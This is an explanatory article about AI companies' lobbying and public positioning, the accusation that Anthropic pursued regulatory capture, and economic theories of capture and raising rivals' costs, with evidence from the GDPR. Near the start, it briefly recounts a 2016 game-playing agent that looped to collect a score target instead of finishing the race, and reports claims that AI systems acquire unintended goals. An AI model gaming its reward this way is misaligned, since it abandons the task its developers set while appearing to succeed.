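# Strategic lobbying and public positioning by AI firms to shape regulation

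## What do AI firms want from governments, and how do they press for it?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) try to influence the laws that will apply to them. They meet legislators, draft bills, fund election campaigns and argue their case in public, as firms in most large industries do. Unusually, several leading AI firms also ask governments to regulate them and warn that their own products could be dangerous. Critics call these requests a strategy of regulatory capture, which means making regulation serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The firms reply that they are sincere.

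The best-known clash over this came in October 2025, after Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a speech at a conference in Berkeley and published it in his newsletter. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) called advanced AI "a real and mysterious creature" and described Clark as "deeply afraid". He argued that nobody fully understands these systems, that they pick up goals their makers did not intend, and that they have begun to help build their successors. As an example, he recalled a video-game agent from 2016 that learned to drive its boat in circles, on fire, hitting the same high-score barrel repeatedly instead of finishing the race. His request was fairly modest. He wanted the public to force AI companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. He also remarked that a public crisis "gives policymakers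 air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could interpret as a plan to use a crisis to win stronger regulation.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", answered on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

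The argument behind the accusation is that if every state writes its own AI law, a developer has to follow all of them, and a large firm can afford the lawyers more easily than a small one. Sacks later spoke in an interview of "50 different states running in 50 different directions" (Bloomberg, *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California*, 2025). He also held that heavy regulation would lose the United States its lead over China. His colleague Sriram Krishnan accused safety groups of using California to make law for the whole country (Nolan, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, 2025).

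Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive replied at length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that the company had always preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. It had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws because the ban came with no federal rule to replace them, and the Senate had rejected it 99 to 1. Anthropic had then backed SB 53, a Californian law that by his account exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. In response to the charge that Anthropic was harming startups, he pointed out that tens of thousands of them were its customers.

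The Senate vote makes it hard to blame one company for the survival of state AI laws, but it is little evidence of who promoted those laws. The revenue exemption is a stronger part of Anthropic's reply because startups below the threshold escape the burden, though it does not cover larger rivals or a future law with a lower threshold. The remark about customers is an appeal to self-interest: Anthropic would not hurt startups because it would lose money by doing so.

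Many of the people who joined in also had money at stake. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner at a venture firm that had invested in it. Elon Musk, who endorsed Sacks, ran the competing developer xAI. The exchange leaves open whether an AI firm takes a position on regulation because it expects to gain or because its leaders think the position is right, and how an outsider could tell.

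### Who the firms are and what they want

A firm's interests start with how it earns its money, and the main actors earn it in quite different ways.

| Actor | Main source of income |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Subscriptions to ChatGPT and fees for access to its models |
| Anthropic | Metered use of its Claude models, and subscriptions |
| Google | Advertising, then cloud computing; it also develops the Gemini models |
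| Meta | Advertising on Facebook, Instagram and its other services |
| Microsoft | Business software and cloud computing; it also owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Nvidia | Chips for training and running AI models |
| xAI | Subscriptions to its chatbot Grok, and advertising on X; SpaceX owns it |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Venture capital: it profits when the startups it has bought into gain value |

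Google and Amazon compete with Anthropic, but they also own shares in it, rent it computing power and resell its models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). A rule that slowed Anthropic down would therefore help Google as a competitor but hurt it as a shareholder and supplier.

AI developers have reason to want governments to limit their liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, because they face unpredictable costs if courts can make them pay for whatever strangers do with their models. Developers may also want a single national rule. Sacks and Amodei both want one, but they disagree about what states should be allowed to do until Congress passes it.

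AI firms also want government contracts. The Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year, $200 million agreement in July 2025, though the two fell out publicly the following year. Anthropic also offered Claude to the rest of the federal government for one dollar, a price that makes sense only if having the government as a customer is worth more than the fee. Firms want legal access to training data too. Developers train models on huge amounts of text and images that other people own, and in March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect developers' freedom to train models on copyrighted work.

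The firms differ most clearly on chip exports. Nvidia can sell more chips if it is allowed to sell them in China. Anthropic sells no chips, and a ban would hold back its Chinese rivals. Amodei has likened such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", a comparison that the journalist Derek Thompson raised with Clark in an interview. Anthropic could support a ban out of conviction or commercial interest, so its motive can't be inferred from its position alone. Anthropic also stopped selling its own services to Chinese-controlled companies, giving up significant revenue by Amodei's account, which is slight evidence of conviction.

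Finally, a firm can want rules that bind its rivals. Amodei has repeatedly asked Congress to regulate all frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

### How they press for it

Private meetings leave less of a public record than other forms of lobbying. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that Amodei met Trump administration officials and senators in December 2025 to discuss AI policy and export controls. In September 2026 he dined privately with the president. The two reportedly discussed AI regulation, but Lansing (2026) noted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that the specifics never came out. Federal law requires lobbyists to report each quarter what they spent, which issues they worked on,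 and which chambers and agencies they contacted, but not what they said.

AI firms also do not have to publish the bills they write. A legislator's office has few staff and many subjects to cover, so a company that brings finished legal text saves the office weeks of work and gets to choose the definitions. Anthropic circulated such a draft in Congress in 2026. The public learned of it in October because Politico obtained a copy. Three people had also described the effort to Politico, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Anthropic then confirmed the draft, and a spokesperson said it turned proposals the company had openly advocated since June into legal text, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

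Written comments are easier to follow because agencies often invite and publish submissions when they plan a policy. Anthropic sent one to the White House science office in March 2025. After the administration released its AI Action Plan that summer, Anthropic noted in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission. Anyone can compare the two documents, but a match is weak evidence of influence because the White House may have wanted, for example, faster permits for data centres anyway.

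Firms also make their case on the record when they testify. Anthropic's head of national security gave the Senate a written statement on competition with China, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). But an executive who appears at a public hearing may also brief lawmakers in private. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a public session with the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Two days earlier, he had briefed two House committees behind closed doors, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026).

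Election spending goes largely through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. The super PAC Leading the Future, whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supports candidates who favour light regulation. Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor may be a non-profit group that does not have to name its own, so the original source of the money can stay hidden.

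A firm can also adopt a rule voluntarily before it becomes law. Amodei wants a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors, and Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of it internally. Such commitments can show lawmakers that a rule is workable, but the firm takes on some of the burden before its competitors have to. Although the commitments are public, outsiders usually find it hard to check whether the firm keeps them.

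Lawsuits are well documented because complaints and rulings are normally public. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

Readers can see what a firm asks for in a public statement, but not its motive. On 30 November 2026, Amodei published an essay setting out five principles for AI legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, noted that Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress. That timing would suit a lobbyist, but it would also suit someone who was worried about AI and had waited years for a Congress willing to act.

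The public record covers AI firms' general positions much better than the exact wording they seek, even though the wording determines who bears the cost of a law.

### The vocabulary of AI rules

Under licensing, a developer needs the government's permission before it may release a model, or in stricter versions before it may train one. Sacks, who had left his White House post but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, attacked the idea in August 2026 as "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. He predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, but conceded that big chains probably find compliance easier. The comparison is also weak because opening a restaurant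 costs far less than training a frontier model, so the number of competitors would differ greatly even without regulation.

Transparency rules require much less. The developer may release what it likes but must publish certain facts. SB 53, which makes the largest developers disclose their safety protocols, is mainly of this type. Audit rules add checks by an outsider. In the draft bill that Anthropic circulated, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically test a company and its models. The company could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger of the kinds listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it to the department.

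Preemption and coverage thresholds also determine whom a rule applies to. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. It appeals both to firms that want uniform rules and to firms that want weak ones, because a weak federal law with strong preemption overrides stricter state laws. A coverage threshold is the amount of computing power, spending or revenue above which a rule applies, such as the $500 million in SB 53. Amodei relied on thresholds again in August 2026, when he wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors.

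Thresholds do less to settle the dispute over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Sacks said in July 2026 that the American firms Cursor and Thinking Machines had both built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. He was objecting to the suggestion that theft of intellectual property had tainted such models, and ChinaTechNews's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) quoted him as saying that Anthropic's motive was that it "doesn't want to have the competition". Once a developer has released the weights, it cannot recall them or watch how people use them. This is a real safety problem, and it means that a rule requiring monitoring or withdrawal falls hardest on open models. Open models are also a cheap substitute for what Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models while dealing with their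 particular risks.

### Two explanations

The strategic explanation is that a firm takes a position because it expects to gain from it. Critics on both the American right and left have voiced versions of this suspicion. Doescher (2026), writing from the right in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued that Anthropic needs to keep its place in an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Noah (2026) wrote from the left in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* and supported regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The explanation applies just as well to firms that oppose rules, since an investor who owns startups also has something to gain from calling every AI law a threat to startups.

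Under the sincere explanation, a firm's leaders believe their position is right and would take it even if the firm gained nothing. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", but that is one experienced reporter's impression. Clark's own essay provides better evidence. He and Amodei wrote about the burning boat in 2016, while working at OpenAI, and Anthropic made its first commercial sales only in 2023, so their worry predates the business. This does not show that the worry motivates Anthropic's support for every bill it backs.

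In its October 2026 prospectus for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that the rules it supports could raise its costs and "slow our growth relative to competitors", in a passage that Lansing reproduced. False statements in a prospectus are punishable under securities law, so the warning carries some weight. But lawyers fill these sections with every conceivable risk, and saying that something "could" happen commits the company to very little.

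Both explanations can be true of the same firm. Albergotti also cited the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's employees are genuinely concerned but still thinks the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, described how Anthropic itself connects the two motives, with commercial success giving it influence in Washington that it can use to argue for safety. On that theory, almost anything that makes money also serves the mission, which suits the company and makes the theory hard to test. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes its duty, as a public benefit corporation, to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the long-term benefit of humanity.

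A firm's sincerity does not settle whether the rule it proposes is a good one. A firm may back a law that protects the public only for profit, or write one that shuts out its rivals because it honestly fears their carelessness. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objected to an industry regulating itself, especially when the proposal comes from the company that is winning the race.

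## What is regulatory capture, and what would prove it?

Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy". Economists and political scientists have argued over that term for half a century, and they still disagree about how common capture is and how to recognise it. The more careful of them would ask for much more evidence than anyone offered in that exchange.

### Regulation as something an industry acquires

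For much of the twentieth century, most economists accepted what scholars now call the public interest theory of regulation, which holds that governments regulate to correct market failures, such as a factory polluting a river or a monopolist overcharging. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, had reason to doubt this because he and Claire Friedland had studied the regulation of electricity companies and found no evidence that it lowered prices, as Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues recount in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*. He wanted to know why regulation existed and why it lasted if it failed at its purpose.

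In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler began with the government's legal power to coerce, which even the richest company lacks. A government can tax people, forbid them to trade and keep newcomers out of a market. Firms can profit from that power, so they have a demand for regulation, and politicians can supply it in return for votes and money. Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

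Stigler thought an industry might ask for a subsidy, for control over the entry of new rivals, for fixed prices, or for rules that hurt competing products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine). He argued that firms usually prefer a limit on entry or output to cash, because the limit keeps the gain for existing firms. His example was the quotas that the United States then placed on imported oil, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. The industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner it attracted.

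Voters put up with this partly because $5 billion a year, spread over roughly 200 million Americans, came to about $25 each, which is too little to make most people study oil policy, let alone organise against it. Refiners had far more at stake. Carrigan and Coglianese, in their chapter *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, explain that a small group with large stakes also finds it easier to organise, and can then reward politicians with campaign money, fundraising and jobs. Voters also can't decide on oil quotas separately, because they elect representatives who settle many questions at once.

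Stigler's statistical evidence gave his theory only limited support. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks. He found higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that long rail hauls may simply indicate a thinly populated state, where a heavy truck endangers fewer people. The same figures could therefore result from protecting road users rather than railways. It is harder to explain the rules in Texas and Louisiana this way. There, a truck that served one railway station could carry 14,000 pounds, but one that served two or more, and so competed with the railway, could carry only 7,000.

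In 1976 the economist Sam Peltzman turned Stigler's argument into a formal model and corrected it. In his model, politicians want support from consumers as well as from industry. Letting a regulated price rise gains them support from producers but loses them support from buyers, so they stop when a further rise would lose as much support as it gained. The industry therefore gets some of what it wants, but seldom all of it. Stigler had noticed a version of this in oil import quotas. The smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, against 3.8% for the largest, because small firms have more weight in politics than in the market.

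Peltzman also saw this balancing firsthand. In 1971 he was on the White House staff, where he worked on a plan to deregulate railways and trucking. In his essay for Lancieri and colleagues, he recalls that Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, had the plan dropped because most members had truckers and a Teamsters union branch in their districts. Ford revived the plan as president in 1975, when high inflation had made falling freight prices worth more to a politician than the truckers' goodwill.

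Deregulation was hard to explain with Stigler's theory, since an industry that had acquired its regulation should have been able to keep it. The consumer and environmental laws of the 1970s were also hard to explain, because Congress passed them over the objections of business. The public interest theory explains those laws better. Peltzman concedes that industries often resist new regulation and then play a prominent part in running it. Most AI rules are still at the early stage, where by his account Stigler's theory works worst.

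### Capture by degrees, and in two directions

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian of economic policy, thought that scholars had come to see capture almost everywhere. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they proposed a narrower definition, under which capture occurs only when an industry, by its own "intent and action", has consistently or repeatedly turned a law or its application away from the public interest and towards the industry's. A single favour does not qualify, nor does a benefit that an industry gains through an official's mistake.

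They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public is worse off than it should be but still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better if the government repealed the regulation or replaced it entirely. In the book's conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter subtract a regulation's ordinary costs (K) and the loss that capture causes (C) from its benefits (B), then ask whether B − K − C is large enough to make the regulation worth having.

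Suppose a safety rule brings benefits worth 100 and costs 60, and a company lobbies for a loophole that costs the public another 25. The public still gains 15, so the capture is weak, and the sensible remedy is to close the loophole. If the loophole had cost 50, the public would have lost 10 and the capture would have been strong. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. People who allege capture often want to scrap the regulation, but showing that a company shaped a rule in its favor is not enough to justify that.

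Stigler and his followers worried about capture by entry barrier, in which established firms gain from strict rules that keep newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss added "corrosive capture", in which firms get officials to weaken a rule, leave it unenforced or never write it. One of their examples is federal preemption of state mortgage laws. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that these laws did not bind the national banks and savings institutions they supervised.

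Moss and Carpenter think weakening is probably now much more common than raising entry barriers, partly because a whole industry can unite behind lower costs, whereas an entry barrier helps some of its firms and hurts others. They are slower to call deregulation capture when a legislature does it than when an agency does, because voters can punish the legislature. By that reasoning, if Congress overrode state AI laws, it would be harder to call the result capture than if a federal agency did so on its own authority.

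### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to supply three things:

- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for critics to show it wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The standard rules out the most common argument, that a firm gained from a rule and must therefore have been behind it. Almost every rule benefits someone, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter has also shown with a mathematical model how a fair regulator can end up favouring established firms. A drug regulator has more data on older companies, so it is less uncertain about their new products and can reasonably approve them sooner, which looks like protection to an outsider. A regulator that had tested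 one AI developer's models for years could favour that developer for the same reason.

Revealing quotations are not enough to prove capture either. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railway president that the new federal railway commission could be "of great use to the railroads". Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one man with a stake in the matter expected the commission to do. Clark's remark about a crisis giving policymakers "air cover" has the same limitation.

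Historians have overturned at least one textbook case of capture by checking the records. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and later scholars blamed established stations that wanted no new rivals. According to *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of the book, Moss and his co-author Jonathan Decker found that engineers feared interference and manufacturers feared that existing radio sets would become obsolete. The broadcasters were divided, and some of them were the strongest supporters of expansion.

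Sacks's accusation against Anthropic, like many such accusations, establishes only part of the case for regulatory capture. He argued that the public interest requires thriving startups, a lead over China and one set of rules. Critics can test those claims, so this part of his case is respectable, though incomplete. Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 is also public. But Sacks did not show that the law moved policy towards the industry's interests. It imposes duties on Anthropic and, by Amodei's account, exempts smaller companies. Nor did Sacks show that California would have acted differently without Anthropic's support. As evidence of intent, he relied on Clark's speech, which is at least as consistent with real fear.

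Sacks accused Anthropic of a capture *strategy*, and a strategy can fail, so he would not need to show that policy had shifted. He would still need evidence that Anthropic was seeking a rule it knew would serve its own interests at the public's expense.

Some scholars think the standard is too strict. Wallach calls it exceptionally demanding and observes that the editors can hardly name an uncontroversial case that meets it. The editors' best candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's count let no new major airline into the market between 1938 and 1971. Even there, they call the proof elusive, and they accept that their standard may miss real cases.

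Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, would presume capture when an agency consistently adopts the policies that regulated firms favour, and would leave the agency to show otherwise. He reasons that most safety laws tell agencies to protect the public as far as is reasonable, while firms usually want as little regulation as possible, so an agency that consistently agrees with firms is suspect. This rule is sensible for an agency with a clear mandate and years of decisions to examine. It is less useful for AI, where the main disputes are about laws that legislators have yet to write and the firms want different things.

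Carpenter's own suggestion for defining the public interest has the same difficulty. In an article for ProMarket, he proposed taking the definition from the statutes Congress has passed, so that capture means departing from what Congress intended. When people are still arguing about what the law should be, there is no such intention to measure against.

### What experts on AI policy feared

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, applied this research to AI. They define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers through an identifiable mechanism. Both conditions must hold, so successful lobbying for a good policy is not capture. This definition is looser than Carpenter and Moss's because it does not explicitly require intent or repetition.

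Most of the work went into the mechanisms. Wei and colleagues identified 15, in five groups.

| Group | Mechanisms | Example from the interviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal engagement | Advocacy; procedural obstruction | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Incentives | Donations, gifts and bribes; private threats; the revolving door between government and industry jobs | A top aide to the Senate majority leader took a policy job at Microsoft |
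| Information | Agenda-setting; information management; information overload | Warnings that regulation would lose the United States an AI race with China |
| Culture | Shared group identity; personal networks; deference to status | Legislators who want to be seen with a fashionable chief executive |
| Intermediaries | Capture of academics, of private regulators such as auditors, and of the media; public relations | Researchers who depend on companies for computing power |

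In January and February 2024, Wei held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society, and asked which of these mechanisms mattered most in AI policy. The experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management in 9. Agenda-setting means getting officials to work on the problems a firm prefers, or to think about them in its terms. Several interviewees worried that voluntary company policies, such as Anthropic's safety framework, would become the template for legislation. An example of information management was OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than about earlier models.

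These figures measure what the experts believed, not how much influence the firms had. Wei showed the interviewees a list of mechanisms, which may have prompted some answers. The sample was not random and excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Still, many of the interviewees had watched the lobbying up close, and most did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy.

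When Wei and colleagues asked interviewees what capture would look like, most described rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Some also feared rules that served one goal, such as innovation, and neglected others. Only three discussed the use of regulation to affect competition. By contrast, Wei and colleagues note that most commentators on AI governance use "regulatory capture" to mean entry barriers, as Sacks did. Two people can therefore agree that AI firms threaten to capture regulation while one wants a stricter law and the other wants no law.

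Two of the three interviewees who discussed competition doubted that AI firms wanted entry barriers. One reasoned that the firms had not yet succeeded commercially and so had little to protect. That was plausible in early 2024 but is out of date now that Anthropic is preparing a stock market listing. The other said that legal barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. This argument still partly holds for frontier models, but much less for companies that build cheaply on open-weight ones. A former congressional staffer was more suspicious and suggested that a large firm may want to turn its existing practices into law. The firm would then pay little extra while its competitors had to catch up, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs.

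In the interviews, two experts also independently brought up Mistral, a French AI company, which may be an example of capture by weakening. Cédric O, a former senior French official, helped found the company and then lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted it from some requirements. The motive and the action are clear, but calling this capture would also require showing that the lobbying changed the law and harmed the public. The lobbying may not have been decisive, because European politicians had their own reasons to be lenient with a local competitor to the American firms.

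The public interest was as hard to define in these interviews as in the older research. The interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they agreed that it should prevent harm, but they differed on the other goals, which included innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty. Someone who prioritizes innovation and someone who prioritizes preventing harm can therefore disagree about whether the same law has moved away from the public interest.

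### Who makes the accusation

People who allege capture usually have interests of their own. In *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) studied 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. She gave the interest groups involved in each one the same definition of capture and asked whether they considered the process captured. Groups that had worked on the same rule disagreed, and those that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to say the process was captured.

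Yackee had predicted this from research on self-serving bias, the tendency to credit one's successes to merit and blame one's failures on circumstances. She also suggests that some groups may deliberately accuse an agency of capture to discredit a rule they dislike. Wallach explains that the accusation is effective because whoever makes it no longer has to show what is wrong with the agency's policy, and can dismiss anyone who defends the policy as a tool of special interests.

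Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations in the AI debate on these grounds. Their examples of apparently self-serving accusations include Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 evidence to the British House of Lords and statements by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, and Meta was releasing open-weight models, so both stood to lose from strict rules on developers. Sacks also fits the pattern. He attacked Anthropic after the Senate had refused to block state AI laws and California had passed SB 53, both defeats for the single national standard he wanted. Advocates of strict AI laws deserve the same suspicion when they blame industry capture for a bill's failure.

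Yackee's finding does not show that such accusations are false. If an industry had captured a rule, the groups that lost would be right to say so, and the winners would have good reason to deny it. That would produce the same correlation. When two groups disagree about whether a process was captured, either one could be wrong.

People who allege regulatory capture out of self-interest can still be right. Wallach recalls that theories of capture helped persuade politicians of both parties to deregulate airlines and trucking in the 1970s, and that there is now a consensus that the public gained from cheaper flights and freight. The companies that wanted to enter those markets had an obvious stake in the argument. An investor in AI startups has one too, but whether a rule shuts startups out depends on what it would cost them to comply, which anyone can try to estimate.

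## How can a rule protect the firms it binds?

Sacks's charge can be true only if a firm can profit from a law that costs it money. The standard explanation in economics is that a rule raising every firm's costs can leave one firm better off if it hurts that firm's competitors more.

### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), a paper on antitrust law, compares this strategy with predatory pricing, where a dominant firm cuts its prices to drive out competitors. The price-cutter loses money immediately, and faster than its smaller victims do, in the hope of later profits that may never arrive. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, because rivals with higher costs soon produce less, even if they stay in the market.

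"Raising Rivals' Costs", a 1983 paper by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, cites American coal mining, where an industry-wide wage agreement raised costs more for small companies that relied on labour than for large ones that relied on machines. Regulation can have the same effect. Salop and Scheffman wrote that a compulsory product standard may exclude rivals "while being virtually costless to the predator".

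In one economic model, a large firm sets the price and many small firms follow it. When the small firms' costs rise, they supply less and the market price goes up. The large firm gains if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its own average cost. If the price rises by 40 cents and its average cost by 10 cents, it earns 30 cents more on each unit. The gain shrinks if customers buy much less when the price goes up.

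That model concerns costs that grow with output, which Hviid and Olczak describe in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* as the theory's traditional focus. Many regulatory costs, however, are fixed. A safety report costs roughly the same to write whether a developer has a hundred customers or a hundred million. Competitors that survive a fixed cost have no reason to produce less, so the cost helps the large firm mainly by driving competitors out or discouraging new ones. The large firm gains only if the extra profit from facing fewer competitors exceeds its own compliance costs.

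Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a firm with $10 billion in revenue, but 20% for one with $50 million. The small firm closes, and the large one keeps $40 million in profit that it would otherwise have lost to competition. If the rule exempted firms with less than $500 million in revenue, the small firm would avoid the cost that closed it, and the large one would pay $10 million and still face that competitor.

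| Rule | What the small firm does | Large firm's compliance cost | Profit it keeps from the rival's exit | Net result for the large firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies to everyone | Closes | $10 million | $40 million | Gains $30 million |
| Applies to everyone | Survives | $10 million | None | Loses $10 million |
| Exempts firms below $500 million | Stays in business | $10 million | None | Loses $10 million |

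The $40 million is generous, because even if the large firm took over all of the small firm's sales, it would have to keep 80 cents of every dollar as profit to gain that much. It could gain $40 million more easily if the small firm had been holding prices down, since raising prices by 0.4% on $10 billion of sales brings in that amount. A small competitor is therefore worth excluding mainly when it offers a cheap substitute for what the large firm sells.

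The number of large firms matters too. If four of them shared the $40 million equally, each would get $10 million, which would only cover its costs, so none of them would have a reason to lobby for the rule.

The example also leaves out the rule's purpose. Salop and Scheffman accept that customers can be better off despite higher prices if the product becomes worth more to them, so a rule that raises rivals' costs can still be a good one.

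### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is an example of a demanding rule that applies to both large and small firms. It restricts how companies collect and share personal data, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Regulators began enforcing it on 25 May 2018.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, hosting and social media buttons. Throughout 2018, their software visited more than 27,000 websites, posing as a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site's pages contacted. One week after GDPR enforcement began, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep the big ones, so market concentration rose by 17%. Most of that increase came from Google and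 Facebook gaining share.

Concentration rose whether or not a website asked its visitors for consent, which suggests that the website owners were making the choice. They may have thought that a big supplier was better or carried less legal risk. This mechanism differs from the one in the invented example. The small suppliers lost business because their customers were nervous, not necessarily because of their own compliance costs. A hospital choosing an AI supplier under a strict new law might be nervous too.

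Both overall effects had disappeared by the end of 2018. In advertising, which regulators examined most closely, concentration rose by 25.3% at first and was still 6.3% above its old level at the end of the year. The recovery is hard to interpret. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have concluded that they could relax. Websites had also been adding suppliers for years before the law, which makes the short-run figures more reliable than the long-run ones.

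*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law took effect to six months after. It found that every supplier lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and analytics. This does not establish that Google profited, because a bigger share of a smaller market may be worth less than its earlier share. Johnson and colleagues did not observe prices either. The French regulator also fined Google €100 million in December 2020 and another €150 million in January 2022 for failing to comply.

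The effect on newcomers looks larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps that were in Google's app store at some point between July 2016 and October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. It is hard to predict which apps will succeed, so a cost that deters entry also keeps out some of the good ones.

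Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Developers who had gone out of business could not answer, so these figures may be too low.

The main weakness of the app study is that it had few unaffected apps for comparison, because the law covers any developer with users in Europe, wherever the developer is based. Part of the drop could therefore have had another cause. The study's estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps also leaves out whatever the extra privacy was worth to them.

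Together, the studies make it plausible that a broad rule with high compliance costs hurts small firms most, but they don't show that any large firm wanted the law for that reason.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Large firms that want such a rule rarely have to make the case for it alone. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a type of alliance he called "bootleggers and Baptists". For much of the twentieth century, Baptist churches in the United States campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, did more business when the legal shops were closed. The Baptists made a respectable public argument, the bootleggers could lobby quietly, and a politician could please both while talking only about morality.

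The two groups did not have to meet or cooperate. The Baptists also helped the bootleggers after the law passed by checking that the police enforced it. Yandle thought such alliances tend to produce poor laws. A special Sunday tax on alcohol might have cut drinking just as much and raised money for treating alcoholism, but it would have done less for the bootleggers.

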